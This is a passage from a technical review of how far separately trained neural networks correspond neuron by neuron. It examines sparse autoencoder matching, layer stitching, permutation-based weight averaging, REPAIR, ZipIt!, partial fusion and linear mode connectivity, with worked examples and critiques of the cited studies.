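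McCann tested this more directly by running the same autoencoder on two networks and correlating each feature's activations between them. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 without the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 with it. With the rotation, between 15% and 51% of the features correlated above 0.5, depending on the place in the network. The rotation helps, but "universal" is too strong a description of the result, because in most places more than half of the features still had no close match.

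McCann trained an autoencoder on each network and found that, in the middle layers, the best-matching decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation. If one network's axes were randomly rotated relative to the other's, the best of 4,096 directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann takes this to mean that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated axes, but the decoder directions lie in the same space, so a rotation would affect them too.

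The autoencoders may have begun with the same random weights and changed little during training. If so, their directions would resemble one another no matter what the networks had learned. They were trained on only 65,536 tokens, or 16 for each feature, whereas Lan and colleagues considered their own autoencoders limited after 100 million tokens. McCann set thresholds for success before the analysis, published the code and has invited others to repeat the test on larger models. Until someone does, the result is best treated as one researcher's finding on a small model.

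### Repeated autoencoders on the same network

All but the last of these comparisons rely on separate autoencoders for the two networks. Autoencoders give inconsistent results even on the same network, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed with repeated runs on GPT-2. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) also cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders differing only in their random seed learn different features.

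Lan and colleagues measured this by training two autoencoders from different seeds on the same Pythia-70M network. The average SVCCA score between corresponding layers was 0.376, while an autoencoder compared with itself scores 1. The two Gemma models scored 0.70 at one pair of layers, so two different networks appeared more alike than one network did to itself. The Gemma autoencoders were better trained, which suggests that autoencoder quality can affect the score more than differences between the networks do. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two autoencoders agreed much better, with an average cosine of 0.9 between paired features.

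If two networks have the same features and each autoencoder recovers a random 60% of them, only 60% of the features found in one network will have a match in the other. Two autoencoders trained on the same network would also agree on 60%. If the match rate between networks were 30% with these autoencoders, the networks would share about half their features. A 30% match rate alone wouldn't show this, because two networks that share all their features would have the same match rate if each autoencoder recovered only 30% of them.

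Autoencoders probably don't miss features at random, though. Peng and colleagues assume that a layer's activations are sums of a fixed set of features, of which only a few are active on any input. They prove that a dictionary with room for $m$ features recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, the features are numbered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. The sum covers the features that are too rare to fit in the dictionary. Common features should therefore appear in every sufficiently large dictionary, while rare ones may come and go.

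The share of features that the proof guarantees will be recovered shrinks as the dictionary grows. If the frequency of the $i$-th feature falls as $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number grows with the square root of $m$. A dictionary eight times as large then has only about 2.8 times as many guaranteed features, so their share falls by almost two thirds. This is a lower bound, and Peng and colleagues found in simulations that autoencoders recover far more.

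They tested the theory on two text embedding models, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on each. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. Features active on more inputs were more likely to persist. When they trained 16,384-feature dictionaries on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched.

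These results suggest that much of the disagreement between autoencoders concerns rare features. Any estimate of the share of features that two networks have in common should therefore include the dictionary size and the matching threshold. However, Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries within one network at a time, so their results don't show whether separately trained networks have the same frequent features.

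### Telling hidden features from missing ones

The simplest control is to train several autoencoders on each network and measure how well those trained on the same network agree. Two networks with identical features should show about the same level of agreement. Researchers could also compare only the features that reappear in most autoencoders trained on the same network. A feature that reappears reliably in one network and never in the other is much better evidence of a real difference than a feature found by only one autoencoder.

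Such a feature could still be present in a form that the autoencoder misses. One could check this by training a classifier to predict the feature from the second network's activations. In the three-feature example, a simple threshold on the neuron that outputs A − C would detect A. If no classifier can predict the feature, the layer probably doesn't represent it, although another layer might. If one can, the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test that, one could remove the feature from each network and compare the effects on their outputs.

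An autoencoder can also find features that come from the data rather than from the network's training. To test for this, Lan and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M with ones trained on a copy with random weights. They found very little similarity, and only about 1% of feature pairs survived their filters. But autoencoders trained the same way on ordinary networks kept only 2–4% of their pairs, so the control would have had trouble detecting much similarity.

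Only the toy networks in these experiments have known features, and they show that superposition can hide a nearly complete match. In the image classifiers, the higher scores in three of four layers fit the same explanation, but Longon and colleagues didn't measure how well two autoencoders agree when applied to the same network, or estimate how many of the unmatched neurons carry shared features.

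McCann's activation test applies the same autoencoder to both networks, which avoids disagreement between autoencoders. Its 15–51% result is still not a reliable estimate of how many features the networks share. The autoencoders had little training data. A rotation also can't undo a different arrangement of features in superposition, so a shared feature could correlate poorly even after the best rotation.

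## How much of the computation survives reordering

Autoencoders are too inconsistent to show how much two networks have in common. A more direct test is to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's, substitute them into the other network, and measure how well it performs.

### Three meanings of "fraction"

The fraction of a network that corresponds to another can mean the share of its neurons that have a partner, such as the 83% of AlexNet's conv1 neurons with a correlation above 0.5. It can also mean the share of the activation variance that the partners predict. Or it can mean the share of task performance that the network keeps when the other network's neurons stand in for its own. (Zeroing universal neurons, as Nandan and colleagues did, measures how much a network needs those neurons, but not whether another network's neurons could replace them.)

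These fractions can differ widely. Suppose a network must report whether a signal $t$ is positive, which it is for half of all inputs. The layer has four neurons with independent outputs. One carries an unrelated signal with variance 97, one carries $t$ with variance 1, and two carry other signals with variance 1 each. If only the strong neuron has a perfect partner in the second network, a quarter of the neurons have partners and those partners predict 97% of the variance, but accuracy falls to 50% because $t$ is missing. If every neuron except the strong one has a perfect partner, the partners predict only 3% of the variance, but accuracy stays at 100%.

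Suppose each network has 100 neurons that all carry $t$ plus independent noise, with enough noise that any two neurons correlate at 0.49. No pair reaches 0.5, and each partner predicts 24% of a neuron's variance. But the next layer can average the 100 neurons, which removes almost all the noise, so either network's neurons work equally well. If the signal and noise are normally distributed, both sets give an accuracy of about 97%.

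| What the networks share | Neurons with a partner above 0.5 | Variance predicted by partners | Accuracy, own neurons → stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong signal | 25% | 97% | 100% → 50% |
| Everything except the strong signal | 75% | 3% | 100% → 100% |
| Many noisy copies of one signal | 0% | 24% | 97% → 97% |

### Joining two networks at one layer

Stitching, which Csiszárik and colleagues used to test their linear maps, measures the performance that a network keeps. If $\varphi$ is the map that connects the first $l$ layers of network A to the remaining layers of network B, the stitched network computes

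$$S(x)=B_{>l}\big(\varphi(A_{\le l}(x))\big).$$

Both networks stay frozen, and only $\varphi$ is trained. The stitching penalty is the average accuracy of the two original networks minus the accuracy of the stitched network. Godfrey and colleagues trace the method to Lenc and Vedaldi (2015). Most later experiments allowed $\varphi$ to be any linear map, so each channel of B could receive a mixture of all the channels of A.

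Godfrey and colleagues also tried a stricter map, which may only reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. For 256 channels, it has 256 adjustable numbers and an ordering, while a full linear map has 65,536 numbers. They chose it because they had proved that ReLU permits no other changes of this kind. If two networks differ only by reordering and rescaling, the strict map can join them without loss. Any loss therefore means that the layers differ in some other way or that the search missed the best ordering.

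Training adjusts numbers in small steps, but an ordering can't be changed that way. Godfrey and colleagues therefore trained a table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1, with a term in the loss that pushes the table towards having a single 1 in every row. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to convert the table into a permutation. This method searches for the ordering that gives the best classification, whereas the matching methods in earlier sections search for the highest correlation.

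Researchers trained 100 copies of the Myrtle CNN on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, reaching an average accuracy of 91.3%, and stitched 32 random pairs at each of the network's four ReLU layers. Stitching with full linear maps lost almost no accuracy at any layer. When the maps could only reorder and rescale neurons, the loss rose up to the third layer and fell at the fourth. It was less than about 10 percentage points at every layer except the third.

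This is a good result for neurons that resemble each other only moderately. In a separate measurement, Godfrey and colleagues scored the similarity of the layers after the best reordering and rescaling. Their score equals $1-\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$, where $c$ is the average cosine between the activation vectors of paired neurons. The scores were 0.62 at the first ReLU layer and 0.44 at the third, which correspond to average cosines of about 0.71 and 0.38. A partner with a cosine of 0.71 accounts for only half of a neuron's squared activity, yet joining the networks at the first layer lost less than 10 of the 91 points.

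Godfrey and colleagues compared the strict map with low-rank linear maps, which compress all the channels into a few numbers and then expand them again. Even a rank-1 map has more adjustable parameters than the strict map (not counting the choice of ordering), but the low-rank maps lost much more accuracy. They take this as evidence that reordering and rescaling explain much of the difference between the networks. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a layer that needs dozens of independent signals can't pass them through four numbers, while a permutation keeps every channel.

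The results were worse for other architectures. Penalties were considerably higher in ResNet20, especially in later layers. They were highest inside residual blocks, groups of layers whose output the network adds to the block's input. There, the strict map did worse than even the rank-1 map. The wider ResNet18 generally had lower penalties, but stitching at one layer inside a block reduced accuracy to chance, and Godfrey and colleagues could not explain why. In vision transformers, reordering and rescaling failed badly after every block. Godfrey and colleagues had expected this because the blocks don't end in a nonlinearity, so features need not align with individual coordinates. De Varda and colleagues' results for the residual stream of language models fit the same explanation.

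Godfrey and colleagues conclude that the neurons of separately trained networks are not simply reorderings of one another, although reordering accounts for a substantial part of the variation. Their test swaps neurons at only one layer at a time. The rest of network B still uses its own trained weights, so it may correct errors that would add up if every layer were swapped.

### Averaging two networks

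Averaging the weights of two networks tests all the layers at once. It usually fails unless the neurons are matched first, even when the networks differ only in the order of their neurons. The three-neuron network at the start of the report has incoming weights (1, −1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and outgoing weights 3, −1 and 5. Its reordered copy has incoming weights (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights 5, 3 and −1. Averaging the two gives incoming weights (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1) and outgoing weights 4, 1 and 2. For the input (3, 2), both original networks output 1, but the averaged network outputs 2.5. The incoming weights of its first neuron are zero because the two neurons averaged there have opposite incoming weights.

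Reordering the second network first avoids this. If $P_l$ is the permutation for layer $l$, the average network has the weights

$$\bar W_l=\tfrac12\big(W_l^A+P_l\,W_l^B\,P_{l-1}^{\mathsf T}\big).$$

The loss barrier measures how much worse the networks between A and B are than A and B themselves. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ hold all the weights of the two networks and $L$ is the loss,

$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_A)-\alpha L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

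In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the right permutation practically removes the barrier between sufficiently wide networks. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, looked for such permutations in three ways. The first matched activations, much as in the 2015 experiment. The second matched weights, using the permutations that make one network's weights as similar as possible to the other's. Because the layers have to be reordered jointly and the exact problem has no known fast solution, they solved one layer at a time with the others fixed and repeated this until nothing changed. This took seconds to minutes. The third method was much slower and adjusted the permutations to lower the loss of the average network directly.

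For fully connected networks trained on MNIST, all three methods reduced the barrier to zero. With the two better methods, the averaged network had a lower test loss than either original. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to reach a zero barrier between two ResNets, but only with networks much wider than the standard design.

Smaller experiments show the same gap between easy and harder tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Training-time Neuron Alignment through Permutation Subspace for Improving Linear Mode Connectivity*, averaged networks that started from the same weights but saw the training data in different orders. Matching neurons by their weights raised the averaged network's accuracy from 59% to 97% for a fully connected network on MNIST, but only from 36% to 54% for a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. These networks should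 have been easier to match than separately initialised ones, which differ in more ways.

### The loss of variance

Imperfect matching has a systematic effect on the average network. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the sums that two matched neurons compute before the nonlinearity, each with a variance of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. In the first layer, both networks receive the same input, so the average network's neuron computes exactly $(X_1+X_2)/2$. The variance of that sum is

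$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\Big)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)+\mathrm{Var}(X_2)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)}{4}=\frac{1+1+2\rho}{4}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

When two neurons are averaged, they keep all their variance if they are perfectly correlated and half if they are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 preserves 75% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.4, which Jordan and colleagues consider typical after matching, preserves 70%.

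The losses build up because each layer receives the weakened output of the one before. In a ReLU network without biases, weaker inputs shrink all of the next layer's sums in proportion, and averaging that layer's neurons shrinks them again. If matched neurons had a correlation of 0.5 in every layer, the variance would fall to 0.75 of its original value after one layer, 0.56 after two, and 0.06 after ten.

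Jordan and colleagues note that the calculation is exact only for the first layer, but their measurements show the expected decline. The variance fell more than tenfold in VGG and ResNet50 networks. In a fully connected network with 35 layers, it fell to nearly zero by the end, so the last layers gave almost the same output for every input and the network couldn't tell the inputs apart.

Biases make the problem worse because they don't shrink along with the inputs. Suppose a neuron switches on when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds its average by two standard deviations, which happens about 2.3% of the time if the sum is normally distributed. If the standard deviation halves, the same threshold is four standard deviations above the average, and the neuron switches on about 0.003% of the time.

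Jordan and colleagues' remedy, REPAIR, multiplies each neuron's sum by one number and adds another. These numbers give the neuron the mean and standard deviation that lie between those of its two originals. For a first-layer pair with a correlation of 0.4, the multiplier is $1/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 1.2. After this correction, the barrier between two matched ResNet50 networks on ImageNet fell from 76 to 20 percentage points of classification error. A barrier of 76 points is practically all the accuracy such a network has, so matching alone had saved almost nothing. (The 67% reduction that Ainsworth and colleagues reported refers to the loss, which can improve a great deal while most answers are still wrong.)

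For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, REPAIR reduced the barrier by 90%, to 1.5 points. An earlier matching method based on optimal transport had left a barrier of 16 points. Across a range of architectures and tasks, REPAIR reduced the barrier by 60% to 100%.

REPAIR changes only the scale and offset of each neuron and keeps the same pairs, so the matched ResNet18 networks must already have contained most of what the averaged network needed. But if the typical correlation of 0.4 applies to them, each neuron predicted only 16% of its partner's variance. Averaging can therefore preserve a far larger share of performance than the share of variance that paired neurons have in common.

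### Why a low barrier does not prove correspondence

Two networks can have a low barrier without a single pair of matching neurons. Suppose two ReLU classifiers without biases each have one hidden layer of 100 neurons, of which 50 do all the work and the other 50 have weights of zero. Reorder the second network so that its working neurons line up with the silent neurons of the first. Averaging halves the incoming and the outgoing weights of every working neuron, so each contributes a quarter of what it did before. The average network's output is then

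$$\tfrac14 f_A(x)+\tfrac14 f_B(x),$$

which is half the average of the two networks' outputs. A classifier's first guess doesn't change when all its outputs shrink in proportion, so the average network guesses exactly like an ensemble, which runs both networks and averages their outputs. Ensembles usually classify at least as well as their members, but here no neuron has a counterpart. Real networks rarely have so many silent neurons, but redundant ones leave similar room.

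The barrier also depends on training details that have no obvious connection to correspondence. Morelli and Eckstein (2026), in *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks*, trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with two recipes that gave about the same accuracy. Matching and averaging two networks from one recipe produced a network almost as accurate as the originals. With the other recipe, accuracy fell from about 94.6% to roughly 80%. The recipes differed in training time, batch size and weight decay, which was five times stronger in the networks that merged well.

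The neurons may have corresponded less under the second recipe. But stronger weight decay may also have made the networks more redundant, and therefore more tolerant of poor matches. The accuracy of the average network doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

A high loss barrier does not prove that neurons fail to correspond. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a counterpart in the other network whose incoming weights and bias are four times as large and whose outgoing weights are a quarter as large. The two neurons correlate perfectly and contribute the same amount to the output. Averaging their weights produces a neuron with 2.5 times the first neuron's incoming weights and bias and 0.625 times its outgoing weights, which makes the contribution 56% too strong.

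A search can also miss a good permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues note that networks of realistic width have too many permutations for a failed search to refute the conjecture. They constructed a pair of solutions that no permutation connects without a loss barrier, but ordinary training doesn't produce such solutions, so the pair doesn't refute the conjecture either. They think thin networks may need a more general linear map than a permutation.

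### Merging only some of the neurons

Full matching averages every neuron with one from the other network, even when no suitable match exists. *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* (Stoica, Bolya and colleagues, 2023) also allows a neuron to merge with another from its own network. The method takes a layer of $n$ neurons from each network and computes the correlations among all $2n$. It then repeatedly averages the most correlated remaining pair until $n$ merged neurons are left. The next layer of each network receives the merged neurons in place of the originals.

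Suppose networks A and B each have a layer of two neurons. Both of A's neurons output a signal $s_1$, and both of B's output an unrelated signal $s_2$. One-to-one matching averages each neuron in A with one in B, so both merged neurons output the average of $s_1$ and $s_2$, and neither signal can be recovered. ZipIt! merges A's two neurons with each other and B's two with each other, so the merged layer keeps both signals.

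Stoica and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks with one hidden layer. An earlier theorem by Entezari and colleagues limits the increase in loss for a layer of $h$ neurons and $d$ inputs to the order of $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If a share Γ of each network's neurons is redundant, the limit becomes

$$\Big(\frac{h}{1-2\Gamma}\Big)^{-1/(2d+4)}\ \text{ for } \Gamma<0.5,\qquad 0\ \text{ for } \Gamma\ge0.5.$$

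When half of each layer is redundant, the merged layer has room for everything both networks need. With less redundancy, the gain is tiny. For example, with ten inputs and a quarter of the neurons redundant, the limit falls by only 3%. The original limit is also a weak guarantee, since halving it would take a layer about 17 million times as wide.

The method can also stop at a chosen layer. The networks then share the merged layers, and each keeps its own remaining layers, which receive its reconstructed signals. This helps because networks trained for different tasks become less alike in deeper layers. Stoica and colleagues merged networks trained on different sets of image categories. Merging within networks improved accuracy by up to 20%, stopping early improved it by over 15% in some cases, and the two together improved it by 20–60% over earlier methods. These figures apply to networks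 trained for different tasks, so they don't show how often neurons lack partners in two networks trained on the same data.

Morelli and Eckstein leave the worst-matched neurons unmerged instead. They use partial optimal transport, the same mathematics as Kapoor and colleagues' partial matching, but usually compare the neurons' weights rather than their activations. A setting α determines the share of each layer that stays separate. At α = 0 every neuron is merged, and at α = 1 the result is an ensemble. In between, each layer has $1+\alpha$ times as many neurons as the same layer in one original network. The separate neurons keep their weights, and those from A have no direct connections to those from B.

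They tested the method on fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 25 neurons, both trained on all of MNIST, and on ResNet18 networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-10. In the ResNet18 experiment, one network saw mostly the even-numbered categories and the other mostly the odd-numbered ones. The table shows the accuracy of equally weighted merges without further training:

| Share of neurons merged | Layer size relative to one network | MNIST, same data | CIFAR-10, different data |
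|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 64.7% | 66.4% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 81.1% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 1.4 | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 88.8% | 87.4% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 94.5% | 90.6% |
| 0% (ensemble) | 2.0 | 95.8% | 91.3% |

The original MNIST networks had accuracies of 95.2% and 94.9%, and the CIFAR-10 networks 79.8% and 76.7%. In both experiments, keeping the worst-matched fifth of the neurons separate recovered about half the accuracy gap between the full merge and the ensemble, as one would expect if a minority of neurons without good partners caused much of the accuracy lost in merging. But the small MNIST networks had to keep most of their neurons separate before the merged network came close to the originals. With 100 neurons per layer, the full merge reached 95.8%, compared with about 97% for the originals.

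Part of the improvement could come from having more neurons. To test this, Morelli and Eckstein widened one of the original networks without changing its function, then trained it further on a small sample of the data. The widened network reached 86.8%, while a partially merged ResNet18 with 20% more neurons reached 88.3% after the same extra training. The second network therefore contributes something that extra neurons alone do not. This control doesn't show that it matters which neurons are kept separate. Testing that would require a comparison with keeping a random fifth of them separate.

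Morelli and Eckstein also compared partial merging with clustering, which can merge any number of neurons from either network. When they reduced two VGG11 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 data to the size of one, merging pairs across the networks was more accurate than clustering (66.3%) or deleting the least important neurons (30.7%). They suggest that a convolutional channel may be more likely to have a role similar to that of a channel in the other network than to that of one in its own.

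This would be useful evidence of correspondence, but the clustering used activations and the pairing used weights, which could also explain the difference. On fully connected networks, clustering often did better. The experiments used only small networks, and Morelli and Eckstein leave larger models to future work.

### One permutation per pair or one per network

Experiments on averaging nearly always compare two networks at a time. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that the results therefore support a weaker claim than researchers often make. Weak connectivity means that for every two networks A and B in a set, some permutation of B removes the barrier to A, though the permutation may differ for each partner. Strong connectivity means that each network has a single permutation, and that reordering all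 the networks this way removes the barrier between every pair.

Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the permutations of A and B, applying $Q_B$ and then undoing $Q_A$ lines B up with A. The converse fails because matches between pairs may not fit together. Suppose each of three networks has three neurons whose activation vectors lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart:

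| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 120° | 240° |
| B | 40° | 160° | 280° |
| C | 80° | 200° | 320° |

Neuron 1 of A matches neuron 1 of B, and neuron 1 of B matches neuron 1 of C, both with a correlation of 0.77, the cosine of 40 degrees. But A's neuron 1 has a correlation of only 0.17 with C's neuron 1. Its best match in C is neuron 3, since their angles, 0 and 320 degrees, are also 40 degrees apart. Any two of the networks can be matched at 0.77, but no way of ordering the neurons in all three achieves this for every pair at once.

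If every neuron had an exact counterpart in every network, following a match from A to B to C would lead to the same neuron as matching A to C directly. Loosely related neurons can produce weak connectivity, while strong connectivity is closer to what a common set of neurons shared across training runs would produce.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that the existing experiments support only weak connectivity, and only for sufficiently wide networks. Their own experiments provide the first evidence for strong connectivity. They reordered two networks to match a third, then measured the barrier between the first two, which had not been matched to each other. The barrier fell, and it fell further in wider networks. They conjecture that strong connectivity holds when the networks are wide enough.

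Sharma and colleagues also matched two VGG-16 networks at the end of training on CIFAR-10 and applied the same permutation to earlier versions of them. The barrier was much lower throughout training. The permutation also worked after they removed the smallest weights from both networks in several rounds. Ainsworth and colleagues had found no barrier-free connections early in training, probably because weight matching relies on large weights that, according to Sharma and colleagues, appear only later. The fact that a permutation found at the end of training also helps early on suggests that the pairing of neurons is partly settled long before the networks are accurate.

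The difference between weak and strong connectivity matters in practice when merging more than two networks. Ainsworth and colleagues' procedure for several networks repeatedly reorders each one to match the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that this average may perform badly, as averages of unmatched networks usually do. It proposes merging in pairs instead, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one, and each step needs only a permutation that fits two networks.

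## Which layers and widths correspond most

Correspondence seems to depend on both depth and width. Joining two small image classifiers by reordering their neurons reduced accuracy more at the third layer than at the first, and averaging whole networks worked best when the networks were wide. The effects of depth and width are hard to separate in ordinary image classifiers because deeper layers usually have more neurons. For example, VGG16 has 64 channels in its first convolutional layer and 512 in its last.

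### Depth under three kinds of map

The 2025 comparison of ResNet and VGG networks by Kapoor and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of depth. They matched neurons one to one between networks trained from different seeds, and also fitted two looser maps to the same activations. If $X_A$ and $X_B$ hold the activations of the two layers, with a row for each neuron and a column for each image, every map is a matrix $M$ that minimises

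$$\|X_B-MX_A\|^2.$$

One-to-one matching requires $M$ to be a permutation. The Procrustes map allows any rotation or reflection, and the linear map allows any matrix. The score is the correlation between $MX_A$ and $X_B$ on images not used to fit the map, averaged over five splits of the images.

Suppose network A has two uncorrelated, equally strong neurons $s_1$ and $s_2$, while network B has $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $s_1$. One-to-one matching pairs the two copies of $s_1$. The remaining pair has a correlation of 0.71, so the average is 0.85. The best rotation or reflection raises the average to 0.92. It can't reach 1 because A's neurons are at right angles and B's are 45 degrees apart. A general linear map predicts B's neurons perfectly.

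In real networks, the linear map scored highest, the Procrustes map scored slightly lower, and one-to-one matching scored lowest. All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth, in all four architectures and on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that rotations account for most of the difference between two runs.

They also write that the deeper layers still score above 0.5, but that can only be true of the looser maps, because the one-to-one score fell to 0.20 in one ResNet18 layer. A neuron that correlates with its partner at 0.20 predicts 4% of the partner's variance. The "strong one-to-one correspondence" they report therefore describes the best layers. In the worst layers, the networks represent most of their shared signals along different axes.

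The same study compared every layer of one architecture with every layer of another. Under both soft matching and the Procrustes map, layers resembled those at a similar depth in the other network. This supports the practice, followed since 2015, of looking for a neuron's partner only in the corresponding layer. It also agrees with the GPT-2 results, where the best match across all layers was usually at a similar depth.

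### How much depends on the axes

Kapoor and colleagues then ran the rotation test on every convolutional layer. The table shows how much a random rotation of the axes lowered the score in the least and most affected layers.

| Network | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 6% to 51% | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50 | −3% to 35% | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 6% to 64% | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 2% to 35% | 42% to 90% |

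The paper calls these figures drops, but a positive score cannot drop by 202%. They make sense if each gap is a percentage of the rotated score, so that 202% means the original axes scored about three times as high as the rotated ones. No rotated layer of that ResNet18 scored below 0.154, so the layer with the largest gap, which gives the clearest evidence of shared axes, must have scored at least 0.46 on its original axes, a fairly good match.

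The gap was wider on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 for every architecture, at both ends of the range. ImageNet has ten times as many categories, so a harder task may produce more strongly shared axes. But its images are also larger and more numerous, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Vision transformers showed no comparable effect.

### Early in training and on unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet networks over the first ten epochs and found that most of the alignment between them appeared in the first epoch, well before the networks were accurate. They attribute it mainly to the shared images, the architecture and early training dynamics, not to the final solution of the task.

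I think this goes further than the experiment allows. They measured alignment over time with the Procrustes map, which ignores the axes, so the result doesn't show when individual neurons pair up. One epoch of ImageNet also contains about 1.3 million labelled photographs, enough for a network to learn a good deal about the task. A better test would train the networks on the same photographs with random labels, which keeps the images and the architecture but removes the task.

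Other evidence suggests that neurons take on their roles early in training. Sharma and colleagues found that a permutation chosen at the end of training also lowered the barrier between earlier versions of the same networks. In GPT-2 small, most of the universal neurons already existed a quarter of the way through training.

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether alignment depends on the test images by using 17 variants of ImageNet that share 16 broad categories with the original but contain different kinds of images. Early layers aligned almost as well on these as on ordinary photographs. Deeper layers diverged, in proportion to the shift in the images according to the longer version of the study. Higher alignment was associated with higher accuracy on the unfamiliar images only in the deeper layers.

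One explanation is that early layers detect edges and corners, which occur in any image, whereas deep layers depend on the objects seen in training. Two deep layers can respond alike to every training photograph and still respond differently to a drawing. Another possibility is that both networks fail on unfamiliar images, leaving little signal in their deep layers to compare. The link with accuracy fits either explanation. In both cases, the share of deep neurons with a counterpart could be lower on unfamiliar images than the usual tests suggest, although nobody has measured this neuron by neuron.

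### Depth profiles in other studies

Four studies of convolutional networks give a profile that runs from the input towards the output:

| Networks | Measure | From input to output |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (Li and colleagues) | Share of neurons with a match above 0.5 | Falls up to conv4, then recovers a little |
| VGG and ResNet (Wang and colleagues) | Share of neurons in a subspace match | Higher near the input, very low in the middle, sometimes high near the output |
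| VGG and ResNet (Kapoor and colleagues) | Correlation after one-to-one matching | Falls |
| Myrtle CNN (Godfrey and colleagues) | Accuracy lost when only reordering and rescaling join two networks | Rises up to the third of four layers, then falls |

Studies using different measures and networks agree that layers near the input correspond better than those in the middle. Width alone can't explain this, because AlexNet's conv3 and conv4 both have 384 neurons, yet the share with a match falls from 37% in conv3 to 8% in conv4.

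The studies disagree about the layers near the output. Wang and colleagues sometimes saw a rise there, which they attributed to the answers that accurate networks share. Such a rise should be weaker under one-to-one matching, since networks can give identical answers without having matching neurons. That might be why Kapoor and colleagues found a steady decline. But it doesn't explain the small recovery in AlexNet, which also appeared in a comparison of single neurons.

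GPT-2 would be a cleaner test of depth because all its fully connected layers have the same width, but the relationship between depth and correspondence is less clear there. Neurons that respond to single words are common among the universal neurons of the first two layers, which resembles the early peak in image networks. But universal neurons were most likely to stay universal during training in the last two layers, and the most frequently active neurons, which lie mostly in the first quarter of the network, had small excess correlations. A simple decline from input to output is established only for convolutional networks, and even there with exceptions near the output.

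### Why early layers match

Neurons near the input may match well because their filters are small. A first-layer filter in VGG has 27 weights, which leaves little room for variety, whereas a filter with 512 input channels has 4,608. The match could also come from the photographs, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and almost any filter's output therefore partly follows brightness and contrast. Or training may lead every network to learn the same useful detectors.

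The scores after rotation suggest that the photographs strongly affect how well layers appear to match. On CIFAR-100, the best-matched layer of ResNet50 scored 0.828, and the best score after a random rotation was also 0.828. If both figures come from the same layer, its high score reflects strong signals common to the whole layer rather than particular neurons. Across the eight combinations of network and dataset in Kapoor and colleagues' study, the best score after rotation ranged from 0.56 to 0.83. A high correlation in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that individual neurons match until one subtracts the score after rotation.

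Untrained networks are a second control, because they have filters of the same small size and receive the same photographs as the trained networks. Comparing two untrained networks measures how much agreement arises without learning, and pairing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether trained networks agree on the same signals that untrained networks do.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made all of these comparisons at the last layer before the output, using dimensions of the representation instead of neurons. For each of 162 vision models, they computed how similar the model's responses were for every pair of 22,248 object photographs. They then broke these similarities into 50 dimensions, each giving every photograph a non-negative weight. A dimension might give high weights to animals or to red things.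 Rotating a layer doesn't change the similarities, so the dimensions carry no information about which neurons produce them.

The remaining steps resemble neuron matching. Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of two models one to one with the Hungarian algorithm and scored each pair by its squared cosine. They corrected the scores for chance by shuffling the photographs, and averaged the results over all the other models. The mean scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

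| Comparison | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Trained models with one another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks with one another | 0.223 |
| Untrained networks with trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels with trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise with trained models | 0.030 |

Untrained networks agreed with one another slightly more than trained networks did, so architecture and images alone can produce as much agreement as training does. But the untrained networks had almost nothing in common with the trained ones. Training apparently replaces one shared set of dimensions with another, and the agreement among trained networks is not left over from their starting weights.

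The same may be true of neurons. Brown and colleagues found that untrained ResNet20 networks usually matched better than trained ones, but they averaged over the layers and did not compare trained networks with untrained ones. Comparing trained pairs, untrained pairs, and mixed pairs at each layer, with a rotated baseline for each comparison, would show how much of the match in early layers is learned. None of the studies described here has reported these results for the neurons of an image classifier.

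### Why width could improve matching

Wider layers should match better if training draws every neuron independently from one distribution. Each neuron can be represented as a point in $d$-dimensional space, for instance by its weights. Two runs with $N$ neurons per layer then give two random samples of $N$ points from that distribution. Larger samples are denser, so each point in one sample tends to have a closer partner in the other.

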